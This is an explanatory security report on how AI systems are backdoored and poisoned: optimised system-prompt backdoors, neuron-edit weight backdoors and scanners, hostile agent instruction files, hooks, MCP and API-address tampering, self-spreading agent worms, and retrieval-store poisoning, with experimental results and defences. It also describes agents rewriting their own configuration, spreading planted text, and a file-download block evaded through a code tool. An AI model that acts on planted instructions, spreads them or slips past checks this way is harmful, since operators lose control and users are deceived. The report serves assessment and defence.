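Matsuoka lists other possible triggers: rare phrases, combinations of ordinary terms, dates, the organisation or language involved, text that a tool returns, the name of a connected tool, and conditions that build up over several turns. Some of these exist only in the finished system, so an assessor who tests the same model in a plain chat window, without the retailer's tools and documents, may never activate the trigger.

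Matsuoka also defines two terms that are useful in an assessment. An implant is latent if it changes what the system will do in some future case but has no effect in ordinary use. It is durable if it survives after someone clears the current context. The planted sentence about suppliers is both. One that favoured the supplier for every order would be durable but not latent, so routine use might expose it. If an employee pastes in an email with a hidden instruction about large orders, the instruction may be latent for the rest of that conversation, but closing the conversation removes it unless the assistant has saved it somewhere.

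The formula idealises the behaviour without the trigger as simply benign, but any added text may slightly change answers it was not meant to affect. A defender might therefore notice a backdoor without finding its trigger. Experiments have measured how large these side effects can be.

### Experiments with hidden conditions

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), Rui Zhang and colleagues hid conditional instructions in the prompts of customised models, which anyone can make by writing instructions for an existing model and sharing the result. Particular words, sentence structures or topics triggered the hidden instructions. Someone who read the prompt could find them, but users of a customised model often can't see the prompt.

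*SPECTRE* (Pham and Le, 2025) describes an attack using a system prompt with no explicit "if" rule. The attacker uploads a helpful-looking prompt to a public marketplace, where others download it. To create the prompt, a program searches for wording that leads a model to answer one chosen question wrongly while answering others as usual. It starts with a fluent prompt that a language model has rewritten several times, then tries small changes to individual words, including typos, and keeps the ones that help. The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the model, and Pham and Le put the cost at about $2 per target question. They published the work again at a conference in July 2026 under the name *PARASITE*.

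In their first test, they tried only to make the model answer the chosen question incorrectly. They optimised each prompt on 10 phrasings of that question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Each cell gives the score with a hand-written prompt first, then with the poisoned prompt.

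| Model | Ordinary questions | Chosen question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.1 → 63.8 | 54.0 → 33.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 85.0 → 66.8 | 96.5 → 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 52.1 → 44.0 | 100 → 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 → 50.3 | 95.5 → 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2 → 71.4 | 99.3 → 52.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.2 → 61.0 | 99.6 → 69.5 |

The attack clearly damaged answers to the target questions. Pham and Le also claim "minimal degradation to general capabilities" in their abstract, but this understates the drop in the four open models, which lost between 6 and 18 points on ordinary questions. An operator who had recorded the earlier scores could notice a drop of that size. GPT-4o-mini lost nothing on ordinary questions, but Pham and Le tried only ten target questions on each commercial model.

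The second test was harder because the model had to give a specific wrong answer that the attacker had chosen, on subjects such as politics and health. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attacker's answer scored 84.4 when the question offered two options and 84.0 when the model answered freely. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 45.0 and 52.5. Random guessing between two options would score about 50, so the 45.0 is weak evidence of control. A model that usually answers correctly should choose the false option less often than chance, so 45.0 could still reflect some influence, but there is no score for GPT-4o-mini with an unaltered prompt to compare it with.

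Pham and Le had GPT-5, two commercial-style safety filters and a grammar check examine the poisoned prompts, and each flagged fewer than 7% of them. GPT-5 caught about 81% of the prompts from an older method, which produces obvious gibberish. Strict grammar checks are of little use because many harmless system prompts also contain mistakes. Having a model correct the errors before use did not reliably stop the attack either. With DeepSeek-7B and two-option questions, the attacker's score fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. When models answered freely, the corrections disrupted the attack, but Qwen2.5-7B's score on ordinary questions fell from 41.6 to 21.7.

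If an operator wrote and stored the prompt, comparing it with the approved version will still reveal any of these changes, even a single misplaced letter, whether or not anyone understands its effect. Someone who downloads a prompt has no earlier version to compare it with. If the prompt is already poisoned when they record it as their baseline, it will pass every later check.

### Whether a current model would refuse or raise the alarm

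None of these results shows how a current model would respond, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 date from 2023 and models have improved a lot since. That improvement could help defenders, since a stronger model is better at detecting dishonest instructions, but it could also help attackers, since the model is better at following a complicated condition exactly. Within the Qwen2.5 family, from 3 to 32 billion weights, Pham and Le found that larger models kept more of their ordinary performance under a poisoned prompt, which would make the tampering harder to notice.

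The GPT-5 result comes closest to testing whether a newer model would recognise a bad prompt, and it is discouraging. But the test was narrow, because GPT-5 was checking prompts with no openly hostile sentence. A plain order to deceive customers would be far easier to recognise. Pham and Le scored answers for accuracy, so they did not measure how often a model warned the user that its instructions looked wrong.

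Under the published rules described earlier, a model is more likely to refuse a flagrant instruction than one that looks like an ordinary business decision. A real company might prefer one supplier for large orders because of a volume discount, so a model might not refuse an instruction to favor one.

An operator can measure how the model responds to an altered system prompt by putting a few unauthorised but harmless instructions into a test copy of the system, some flagrant and some ordinary-looking, and recording how often the model complies, refuses or mentions them. The operator should also check who learns of a refusal. If the model tells an employee that it won't follow part of its instructions, the employee may ignore this and try again, and the security team won't hear of it unless the harness can pass the message on.

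### How a backdoor in the weights compares

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor in the weights as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Matsuoka's formula also applies without change to this case, with the rule in θ instead of m.

Researchers have planted backdoors in model weights by poisoning training data, by training a finished model further and by editing the weights directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing a few neurons (small units of the network) can be enough. Their method, Lazarus, alters neurons that normally have almost no influence on the output. The trigger then activates these neurons, which force the model to write a short fixed text, such as a command. The attacker doesn't retrain the model, but can refine the edited neurons with a few hundred small adjustments.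 Claude Code discovered the central idea in February 2026, so an attacker may not need much expertise.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open model for command-line work, using 23 example sessions. The model then produced the planted text in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. In Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, editing six neurons had a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The tests measured what the models would write next in recorded sessions. They have not yet been repeated with agents that act freely from start to finish.

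The edits barely changed benchmark scores. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and two edited versions each completed 37. On competition mathematics, the edited versions solved between 57.5% and 60.4% of the 2025 problems on a first attempt, compared with 61.7% for the original. On the 2026 problems, they solved almost exactly as many as the original. An assessor could easily attribute such differences to chance.

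Backdoors in prompts and in model weights can both take few resources to create, but they require different access. To edit a prompt, an attacker needs write access to a database row or text file, which many employees and programs have. To edit weights, they must reach the stored model. An operator who uses a model through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't hold the weights, so for that operator the prompt is much more exposed. The risk from weights is greater for organisations that download open models or build their own. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access they need, but that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

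An attacker can also specify more with a prompt than with a Lazarus edit. The edit forces a fixed sequence of tokens, using roughly one neuron per token, and a harness will run a command only if its format is exactly right. When Zeng and colleagues trained one edit to cover several agents' formats, it produced the full action in 26% and 75% of test cases for two agents whose formats were included in the training, and in 40% for one whose format was not. With a prompt, the attacker can leave the format to the model and describe a general policy about suppliers instead of one exact output. Backdoors trained into the weights can be more flexible than Lazarus edits, but they take more resources to make.

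Restoring a clean copy of the prompt removes a prompt backdoor completely. Replacing the model does not, because the harness gives the planted sentence to the new model too. Restoring the prompt does not remove a weight backdoor, so the operator needs a clean copy of the weights. More training may not remove it either. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind a backdoor scanner that Microsoft released in February, cites a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that such backdoors resist standard safety training.

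File checks work the same way for system prompts and model weights. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, changes if anyone alters one letter of a prompt or one number in the weights. Each hash covers only the file it was computed from, so the prompt and the weights need separate hashes. Neither hash can detect tampering that happened before it was recorded. A signature from the model's developer helps verify downloaded weights, and Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes. They add that a signature establishes who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

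If a check shows that a prompt has changed, a person can read the difference, though the purpose of an optimised prompt like Pham and Le's may still be unclear. Weights need scanners because nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. A weight scan would not detect the purchasing backdoor, because the weights are unchanged from the developer's release.

Zeng and colleagues tested a scanner that looks for neurons with unusual weights, without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). At that rate, if one downloaded model in 1,000 had such an edit, the scanner would raise about 97 false alarms for each edited model. They also asked two leading models to inspect the weights. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on almost all the clean ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93%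 of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones. All the edited models came from three originals and one kind of edit, so other kinds of edit might be harder to detect.

Comparing a model's weights with the originals is more dependable, because legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the unmodified original. Microsoft's February scanner instead tries to reconstruct the trigger. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models but concentrates on fixed triggers. It would presumably have more trouble reconstructing a condition such as an order above £10,000, which many different requests can satisfy.

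An operator who runs a downloaded model can't assume that it will follow its system prompt just because the prompt is intact. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues) describes a model provider who hides a trigger in the weights before a customer fine-tunes and deploys the model. Anyone who knows the trigger can then make the model bypass its system prompt, including the safety rules in it, even though the prompt file passes every check.

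## What an altered agent configuration can do

An edited system prompt has an effect only if the model follows it, but the harness acts directly on several other parts of an agent's configuration. For example, if a coding agent's settings contain a hook for the start of a session, the harness runs the hook's command as soon as the agent starts. Training the model better doesn't prevent this, because the model isn't involved in running the command.

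Other settings give the agent more authority. A rule that lets it run any command without asking does no harm by itself, but it removes the approval step where a person might have stopped a later attack.

| Element | What an attacker gains by changing it | Does the attack need the model's cooperation? | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Text that the agent loads in every session in that folder, or in every project if the file is user-level | Yes | Until someone removes the text |
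| Hook | A command that runs with the user's access | No | Until someone deletes the hook; it runs at every matching event |
| Permission list | Fewer questions to the user and fewer blocked actions | The change itself doesn't, but the agent must still attempt the action | Until someone restores the list |
| MCP server entry | A program started on the user's machine, or a connection to the attacker's server | Starting the program doesn't; using its tools does | Until someone removes the entry |
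| API address | The agent's prompts and key, and control over the replies | No | Until someone restores the address; a stolen key works until someone revokes it |
| Skill | Instructions and scripts for one kind of task | Usually | Until someone removes or replaces the skill |

The last column covers only the setting. A command that runs once can install a program that stays on the machine after someone repairs the setting.

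### Instruction files

An instruction file is the part of an agent's configuration most like a system prompt, since the model has to follow its text. But a coding agent can usually run commands, so bad instructions can do more damage. The file is also easier to tamper with because it is stored with the project's code. Any contributor may be able to propose a change to it, and everyone who copies the code also gets the file.

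In July 2025, an attacker added an instruction to the public source code of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The instruction was to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. Amazon shipped the instruction in an official release of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor. The company replaced the release and said that a syntax error in the attacker's code had stopped it from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

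Forever's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an AGENTS.md file planted in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but its instructions made a coding agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent could install malware or hand over its login token. Forever sells protection against such attacks. Its software had stopped the agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package, and its staff traced the agent's decision to the file.

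Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever says a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose the file's name. Its researchers built a test page that saved the file when a visitor clicked away. They then ran the attacker's original file in an isolated virtual machine, where Codex followed it and downloaded and ran the live malware. Forever says it reproduced the attack on Claude Code as well. The tests show that a website could have planted the file, but an employee might equally have unpacked it from an archive, or other malware might have written it.

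Forever also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This seems too strong, since operating systems already ask for confirmation before they run a downloaded program, and a harness could do the same before it loads an instruction file from the Downloads folder.

An attacker can sometimes replace an agent's instructions without editing the existing file. Li and colleagues' study of 12 harnesses found that Codex ignored a project's AGENTS.md if the same folder contained AGENTS.override.md. Suppose the furniture retailer uses Codex to review proposed changes to its website's code, with the review rules in AGENTS.md. An outsider proposes a change that includes an override file. Codex loads the outsider's rules instead of the retailer's and may then approve code it should have rejected. AGENTS.md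 is unchanged, so checking only that file would not reveal the attack.

### Hooks

Criminals have already used hooks in a large attack. Mini Shai-Hulud is malware that spreads through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, analysed the wave of 11 May 2026 for StepSecurity, the security company that detected it. In that wave, the malware wrote hooks into the settings of Claude Code and VS Code and searched more than 100 file locations for passwords and keys. A group known as TeamPCP started the wave by hijacking the release process of TanStack, a popular family of web development packages, and publishing 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The malware then spread to UiPath and others by using stolen publishing rights to release infected versions of the victim's other packages.

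Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes the hook in an attack that began with a different stolen npm account. When Claude Code opened an infected project, the start-up hook ran a script that downloaded the software it needed and restarted the credential-stealing malware. The malware read more than 80 environment variables (settings that often hold keys) and more than 130 file locations, then sent the results to a server disguised as one that collects routine performance data, all without any output in the terminal.

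The malware already had the developer's access when it wrote the hook, so the hook added only a way to return. Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud* notes that uninstalling the npm package leaves the hooks in place. A developer who removed the package and replaced every password, but missed the hook, could have had the new passwords stolen at the next session. The malware also stole agent settings. According to VentureBeat, it copied the files that list MCP servers for Claude and for Kiro, another coding agent, because these files hold keys to outside services.

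The infected TanStack packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of the pipeline that built them. The records were accurate because the attackers had published through TanStack's real pipeline. Checking them would not have revealed that someone had taken over the pipeline.

The damage varied between victims. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders stayed within the company's GitHub environment, where it keeps its code, and did not reach customers' production systems.

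A harness can ask for consent before it runs a project's hooks, but the user has to understand the question. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, tested this in Claude Code for the security company Check Point. They put a harmless hook in a project's settings to open the calculator. When they started Claude Code, it asked whether they trusted the folder and said it would run files only "with your permission". They agreed, and the calculator opened without another prompt. They reported the problem on 21 July 2025, and by 26 August Anthropic had replaced the question with a clearer warning. The new wording should help someone who opens a stranger's project, but it would presumably do less for a developer whose own project gained a hook months after they trusted it.

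### Permission lists and MCP server entries

An attacker who can edit the permission list can add a permission or delete a prohibition. Neither edit runs anything, so nothing unusual happens at the time. Suppose the retailer's developers require the agent to ask before it publishes changes to the live web shop, and an attacker deletes that rule. Perhaps weeks later, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, possibly from a different attacker, and publishes a change that a developer would have refused.

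An MCP server entry for a local server contains the command that starts it, so an attacker who writes the entry can choose a program for the harness to run. An entry for a remote server contains an address, and whoever controls that address receives what the agent sends to the server's tools and decides what text comes back. They can also change the tools later without editing the configuration again, so a configuration check would not detect the change.

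Donenfeld and Vanunu found a way around Anthropic's first fix, which made Claude Code warn users before it started a project's MCP servers. A different setting in the same project could approve all those servers in advance. The test command then ran before the user could read the warning, and opened a calculator on top of it. Anthropic fixed this flaw on 22 September 2025 and published it on 3 October as CVE-2025-59536, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The warning had failed because the person who wrote the request to start the servers could also write the approval. An assessor can look for the same weakness in any harness by checking whether a project's own files can change the rules that apply to that project.

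### API addresses

The harness sends each effective prompt to an API address, normally that of the company that runs the model. The address is adjustable so that, for example, a business can route requests through its own gateway. In Claude Code, a project's settings file could change the address through the `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` variable.

Donenfeld and Vanunu set the variable to their own monitoring server and started Claude Code. It sent several requests before they could answer whether they trusted the folder. The requests appeared to include the names of the project's files and its recent commit messages, and each one contained the full API key in plain text. An attacker could have exploited this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, by putting the setting in a useful-looking project. Anyone who copied the project and started Claude Code in it would have sent the attacker their key, even if they then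 said they didn't trust the folder.

A stolen key exposed a whole team's files, because Anthropic's customers can group keys into workspaces with shared file storage that any key in the workspace can reach. The storage service blocked downloads of files that people had uploaded, but users could download files made with Claude's code execution tool, so Donenfeld and Vanunu got round the block by asking Claude to copy a file with that tool. An attacker with one developer's key could also delete the team's files or add false ones, so stealing a key can lead directly to further tampering.

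The two researchers reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) gives 2.0.65 as the corrected version. A 21 January assessment in the record lists no known exploitation, so the only traffic known to have been misdirected is the researchers' own.

Claude Code now sends nothing until the user has accepted the project. A changed address can still do harm, because a user may accept, or an attacker may already be able to edit the settings in the user's home folder. The attacker's server would then receive every prompt and supply every reply. Donenfeld and Vanunu did not test whether it could supply replies, but this follows from how the setting works. The attacker could pass most requests on to the real model, so that the agent seemed normal, and change only selected answers or add a tool call. The harness would still apply its permissions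 to that tool call, but otherwise this one line of configuration could give the attacker as much control as replacing the model.

### Skills

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the most severe threats from skills to a combination of three properties of the format: nothing separates instructions from data, nothing limits a skill to the access it declares, and a user's single approval persists. Once approved, a skill can read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval. In December 2025, security researchers used this gap to run live ransomware through a modified skill. In February 2026, a criminal campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal credentials, and another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

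An installed skill that has been tampered with may keep the approval the user gave the original, unless the harness requires new approval after a change. The consequences depend on the harness, since the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but, by default, with the user's full access in Claude Code. Claude Code also lets a skill's author mark parts of the text as commands. Once the model decides to use the skill, the harness runs those commands and inserts their output into the text, with no further decision by the model.

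An attacker can also disable a skill without writing hostile text or moving or editing the approved file. Kimi CLI, another of the 12 harnesses in the context study, searched a list of folders for skills in a fixed order and stopped at the first folder that existed. If the retailer's security instructions were in a skill in the second folder, an attacker could remove them from the agent's context by creating the first folder and leaving it empty. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, kept the last skill it found under each name, so a skill with the same name in a folder searched later replaced the original.

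### How outside text can reach the configuration

An attacker without write access can try to get the agent to make the change. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation, and their study from September 2026 measures how often harnesses allow it. In their notation, s is a source's content, ρ its role and σ its scope. Escalation occurs when text from source j reappears in source k, so that sⱼ ≃ sₖ (the contents are similar), and at least one of these conditions holds:

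ρⱼ < ρₖ (the text gains a higher-ranking role)

σⱼ < σₖ (the text gains a wider scope, where session < project < user)

The false bank details in the earlier example would typically meet both conditions once the agent had copied them from the supplier's web page into its memory.

A tool called CORA searches for such routes. First, a model reads the harness's code and lists every source that might enter the prompt. CORA then puts a random marker into each source, runs the agent and intercepts its request to the model to check whether the marker appears and in which role. To find the scope, it starts the agent twice in one folder and once in another. CORA found 463 possible sources and confirmed 282, of which 183 entered the prompt in the highest-ranking role. Configuration files accounted for 97, more than any other type.

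Next, CORA paired each weaker source with every stronger one, which gave 1,761 possible routes. It tested each route in two runs. In the first, the weaker source contained an instruction to copy some text into the stronger one. Before the second run, CORA deleted the original, then restarted the agent with an unrelated task, such as summarising the project. It checked whether the copied text was in the prompt and whether the agent carried out the harmless action that the text described.

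With GPT-5.5, the text reached the stronger source on 1,315 routes (75%), and the agent also acted on it in 1,034 cases (59%). The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gave almost the same results, with 1,284 and 1,028. The choice of model mattered more for Claude Code's 51 routes, where the agent acted on the text in 40 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Claude Opus 4.6.

These percentages count routes, so they don't measure the chance that a particular attack will succeed. OpenClaw alone accounts for 468 of the 1,761. The test actions were harmless, so models had little reason to refuse them, and destructive actions might succeed less often. But CORA used a simple template for its instructions, and a skilled attacker could write more effective ones. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released changes in response to the study, so current versions may behave differently.

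The most serious finding for a defender is that 10 of the 12 harnesses let the agent rewrite its own configuration file in the mode that skips approval questions. Many users turn on this mode, nicknamed YOLO ("you only live once"). Claude Code and Aider still required approval for the change. In the other harnesses, an attacker needs to mislead the model only once. If the agent adds a hook to its settings, the harness will run that hook in later sessions, even if the same trick would no longer work on the model.

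### Spread between agents

An agent that can write to its own configuration and send messages can also pass a planted instruction to other agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on OpenClaw. The attack adds two things to the victim's AGENTS.md: a task to carry out at the start of each session, and a rule to pass on the whole planted text whenever the agent is active in a shared chat. The researchers ran the agents on a closed network, with a relay in place of real chat services.

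The researchers tried three ways of reaching the next agent. The infected agent shared a link to a web page that held the text, recommended a malicious skill, or sent the text directly and asked the other agent to adopt it. If the other agent hesitated, the infected one continued the conversation for up to eight turns and could start again twice. The researchers tested each method with three harmful tasks and five models, running each combination 50 times, for 2,250 trials in all. A trial counted as a success only if the text was in the victim's file, the task ran after a restart, and the victim then included the text in its reply to an ordinary message.

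The attack succeeded in 63% of trials. Malicious skills worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The model mattered about as much as the method. MiniMax-M2.5 completed the cycle in 84% of trials and Kimi-K2.5 in 40%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the first attempt succeeded 54% of the time, and further attempts raised this to 78%.

Once the text was in the file, no agent removed it, and it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this, though the agents did not carry out the task every time. In a further 90 trials, the researchers let the infection pass along a chain of up to five agents. It travelled an average of 4.8 steps through skills and 4.1 through web pages, which both deliver an exact copy. It travelled only 3.0 steps through direct messages, because each model reworded the text a little and the instructions became vaguer.

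Some agents passed the attack text on to others without running the harmful command. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the command after a restart, but it sent the text to others in 55% of trials and ran the command in 48%. A defender who watches only for dangerous commands would miss agents that only spread the text. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely when the researchers switched it on, but it is off by default.

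Zhang and colleagues also projected how infection would spread across 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Even with Kimi-K2.5, about 95% would end up infected if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each round of contact. This projection is much weaker evidence than the trials because it assumes that every agent meets five others in every round and that all agents are equally exposed, whereas many real agents talk to no other agent. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and all have since been overtaken. Mini Shai-Hulud spread in the real world, but through ordinary code and stolen publishing rights, without any agent having to persuade another.

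Matsuoka shows why treating all agents as one group can be misleading. His example separates networked agents, which can write to shared storage or send messages, from more isolated agents, which still use some files the networked ones produce. The table gives the average number of new infections one infected agent causes before someone removes it. Matsuoka invented all these numbers to illustrate the calculation.

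| Source of the infection | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

If the two classes never exchanged anything, the infection would die out in both, because each infected agent would produce less than one replacement in its own class (0.75 and 0.45). But they do exchange files. Start with 100 infected networked agents. They infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, 115 in total. Those 115 infect about 78 networked and 48 isolated agents, or 126, and the next generation has about 138. The growth settles at a fixed factor per generation, which is the largest eigenvalue of the table:

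growth factor = (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)) / 2 = (1.20 + √0.97) / 2 ≈ 1.092

At that rate, the number of new infections doubles about every eight generations. When a and d are both below one, the growth factor exceeds one exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d). Here bc is 0.22 and (1 − a)(1 − d) is 0.1375, so the infection grows.

Under this condition, the infection would die out if the retailer lowered b from 0.40 to below 0.25, for instance by checking files before isolated agents use them, and changed nothing else. Matsuoka's own second example lowers all four numbers through measures such as isolating messages and removing infections faster, which reduces the growth factor to 0.381. The calculation applies only to the early stage of spread from agent to agent, not to a malicious update that reaches every agent at once, as the Amazon Q release could have done.

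## What a poisoned retrieval store or memory can do

An attacker can change the material an assistant looks up without touching its instructions or settings. An assistant that reads a false returns policy will give customers the wrong return period, even if its system prompt is correct and it follows every instruction. More people can usually add to a retrieval store than can edit a prompt, and an agent may write to its own memory without anyone reviewing what it wrote.

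### How a passage gets into the prompt

The software first splits each document into passages of, say, 100 words. An embedding model produces the list of numbers, called a vector, for each passage and for each question. The software then gives every passage a similarity score:

S(Q, T) = sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage, and f_Q and f_T are the models that turn them into vectors. The function sim compares the two vectors, often by the cosine of the angle between them. The software ranks the passages by score and puts only the top few, commonly five, into the language model's prompt.

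Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for an attack from this procedure. Let D be the genuine store, Γ the planted passages and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the top passages from both together. The attacker wants the model to give a false answer, R:

LLM(Q, E(Q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

To work, a planted passage must rank among the top passages retrieved (the retrieval condition) and then lead the model to the false answer R (the generation condition). A passage can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a copy of the question would score very highly but contains no answer, and a persuasive false statement may rank too low because its wording differs from the question's. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer.

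Suppose the furniture retailer's store holds two million passages, and an attacker adds three that give the returns period for sofas as 14 days. An employee asks about returning a sofa. The scores here are invented:

| Rank | Passage | Score | Returns period given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planted | 0.91 | 14 days |
| 2 | Planted | 0.90 | 14 days |
| 3 | Returns policy | 0.86 | 30 days |
| 4 | Planted | 0.85 | 14 days |
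| 5 | Delivery guide | 0.71 | None |

The other 1,999,998 genuine passages cover unrelated subjects such as beds and invoices. The planted passages only have to outrank the few genuine ones on the same subject, so a large store offers little protection by itself.

### Adding, editing and writing to the index

An attacker who can only add documents to a store has to make them outrank or outnumber the genuine ones, which remain there. Permission to add documents is the easiest access to get, because stores often take in web pages, suppliers' brochures or customers' comments.

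An attacker who can edit the returns policy itself doesn't face this competition. Changing 30 to 14 barely alters the passage's vector, so the passage should keep its rank. It also keeps the original's title, location and reputation. Most published experiments let the attacker add text but not remove any, so they may understate what someone with edit access can do.

Write access to the vector index allows a further trick. An index entry contains a vector and a text, and the database doesn't normally check that one was computed from the other. An attacker could keep the vector of the genuine policy and replace its text. The policy on the shared drive would still be correct, so an employee who checked it would find nothing wrong. An operator can look for such entries by recomputing each vector from the stored text and comparing the two. (Even read access, which CodeWall claimed for Lilli's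 document chunks, would show an attacker which passages to outrank.)

Some systems allow a similar mismatch by design. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro, describes a system that computes an entry's vector from its title alone but gives the model both the title and the content. A person who can fill in a feedback form can choose a title that resembles a common question and put hostile instructions in the content. Recomputing the vector would not reveal this, because the vector matches the title. Park gives no success rates for the attack.

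### The early experiments

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on 100 questions from each of three public collections, with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. Their attacker could not see the store or query the model. GPT-4 wrote a false text of about 30 words, and the simpler version of the attack added the question itself to that text so that the passage would match the question. With five planted passages per question, the false answer appeared in the output of Google's PaLM 2 for 97% of the questions in Natural Questions, 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO.

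In separate tests of the two parts on Natural Questions, passages that only repeated the question were always retrieved, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. With the false text alone, it succeeded 69% of the time, although only about half of those passages reached the top five results.

The set-up favoured the attacker, who knew the exact wording of each question and planted as many passages as the system retrieved. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted. The attack was less effective against an agent that could search several times before answering, succeeding on 52% to 72% of questions.

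Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents that store past tasks with their solutions and imitate the closest matches. The attack is a backdoor: the planted examples should appear only when a request contains a trigger phrase. A program searches for a phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, where the only nearby entries are the attacker's. It minimises

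L_uni + λL_cpt, subject to L_tar ≤ η_tar and L_coh ≤ η_coh.

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary ones, and L_cpt falls as the triggered requests move closer together. λ sets the balance between the two. The limit η_tar ensures that the model is likely to take the attacker's chosen action, and η_coh ensures that the trigger phrase reads naturally.

Chen and colleagues tried this on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent, with fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned. The agents retrieved the planted examples 82% of the time, and the attack worked end to end 63% of the time. The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of over 80%, but 63% is the safer figure for actual harm. Performance without the trigger fell by less than 1%. The attacker needs to write to the store and get the trigger into someone's request, which is much harder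 than waiting for an order above £10,000.

### What happened when others repeated the attacks

High success rates have not always survived a change of model or store. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks with GPT-4o-mini and then repeated them after adding more correct passages about each question. These are the success rates on Natural Questions for three of the attacks:

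| Attack | Original store | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simpler version | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| AgentPoison, adapted to cause refusals | 99% | 5% | 3% |

The team that reran the attacks suspects that PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from the original 97% to 62% because they had to use a different model, as PaLM 2 is no longer available. Two other attacks, BadRAG and Phantom, fell well short of their published results even though the team followed the original methods. Phantom never succeeded on the collection they tested.

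In the original store, most questions retrieved only one correct passage, which left four places for planted ones. A retailer that states its returns period in its policy, staff handbook and website is therefore somewhat better protected on that fact than on one recorded only once. This repetition gives less protection against attacks that make each planted passage more persuasive, such as CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses a single planted text per question.

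*Confundo* (2026) reports that existing attacks work only when documents are short enough that the software doesn't split them. Splitting can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. The paper presents an attack designed for systems that split documents.

How well an attack works also depends heavily on the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes a single planted document that names the correct answer, denies it and explains why the false one is better. In tests on eight models from four companies, this was the strongest of five single-document attacks on Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better on some models. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models and found all of them vulnerable, though Claude was clearly the most resistant.

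A success rate also depends on what the researchers count as success. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question for Llama-3-8B. The false answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses on HotpotQA, but a second model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine as unclear. Some of the others mentioned the false answer to reject it. With five passages per question, the false answer appeared in 96 responses from Llama-3-8B and 95 from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

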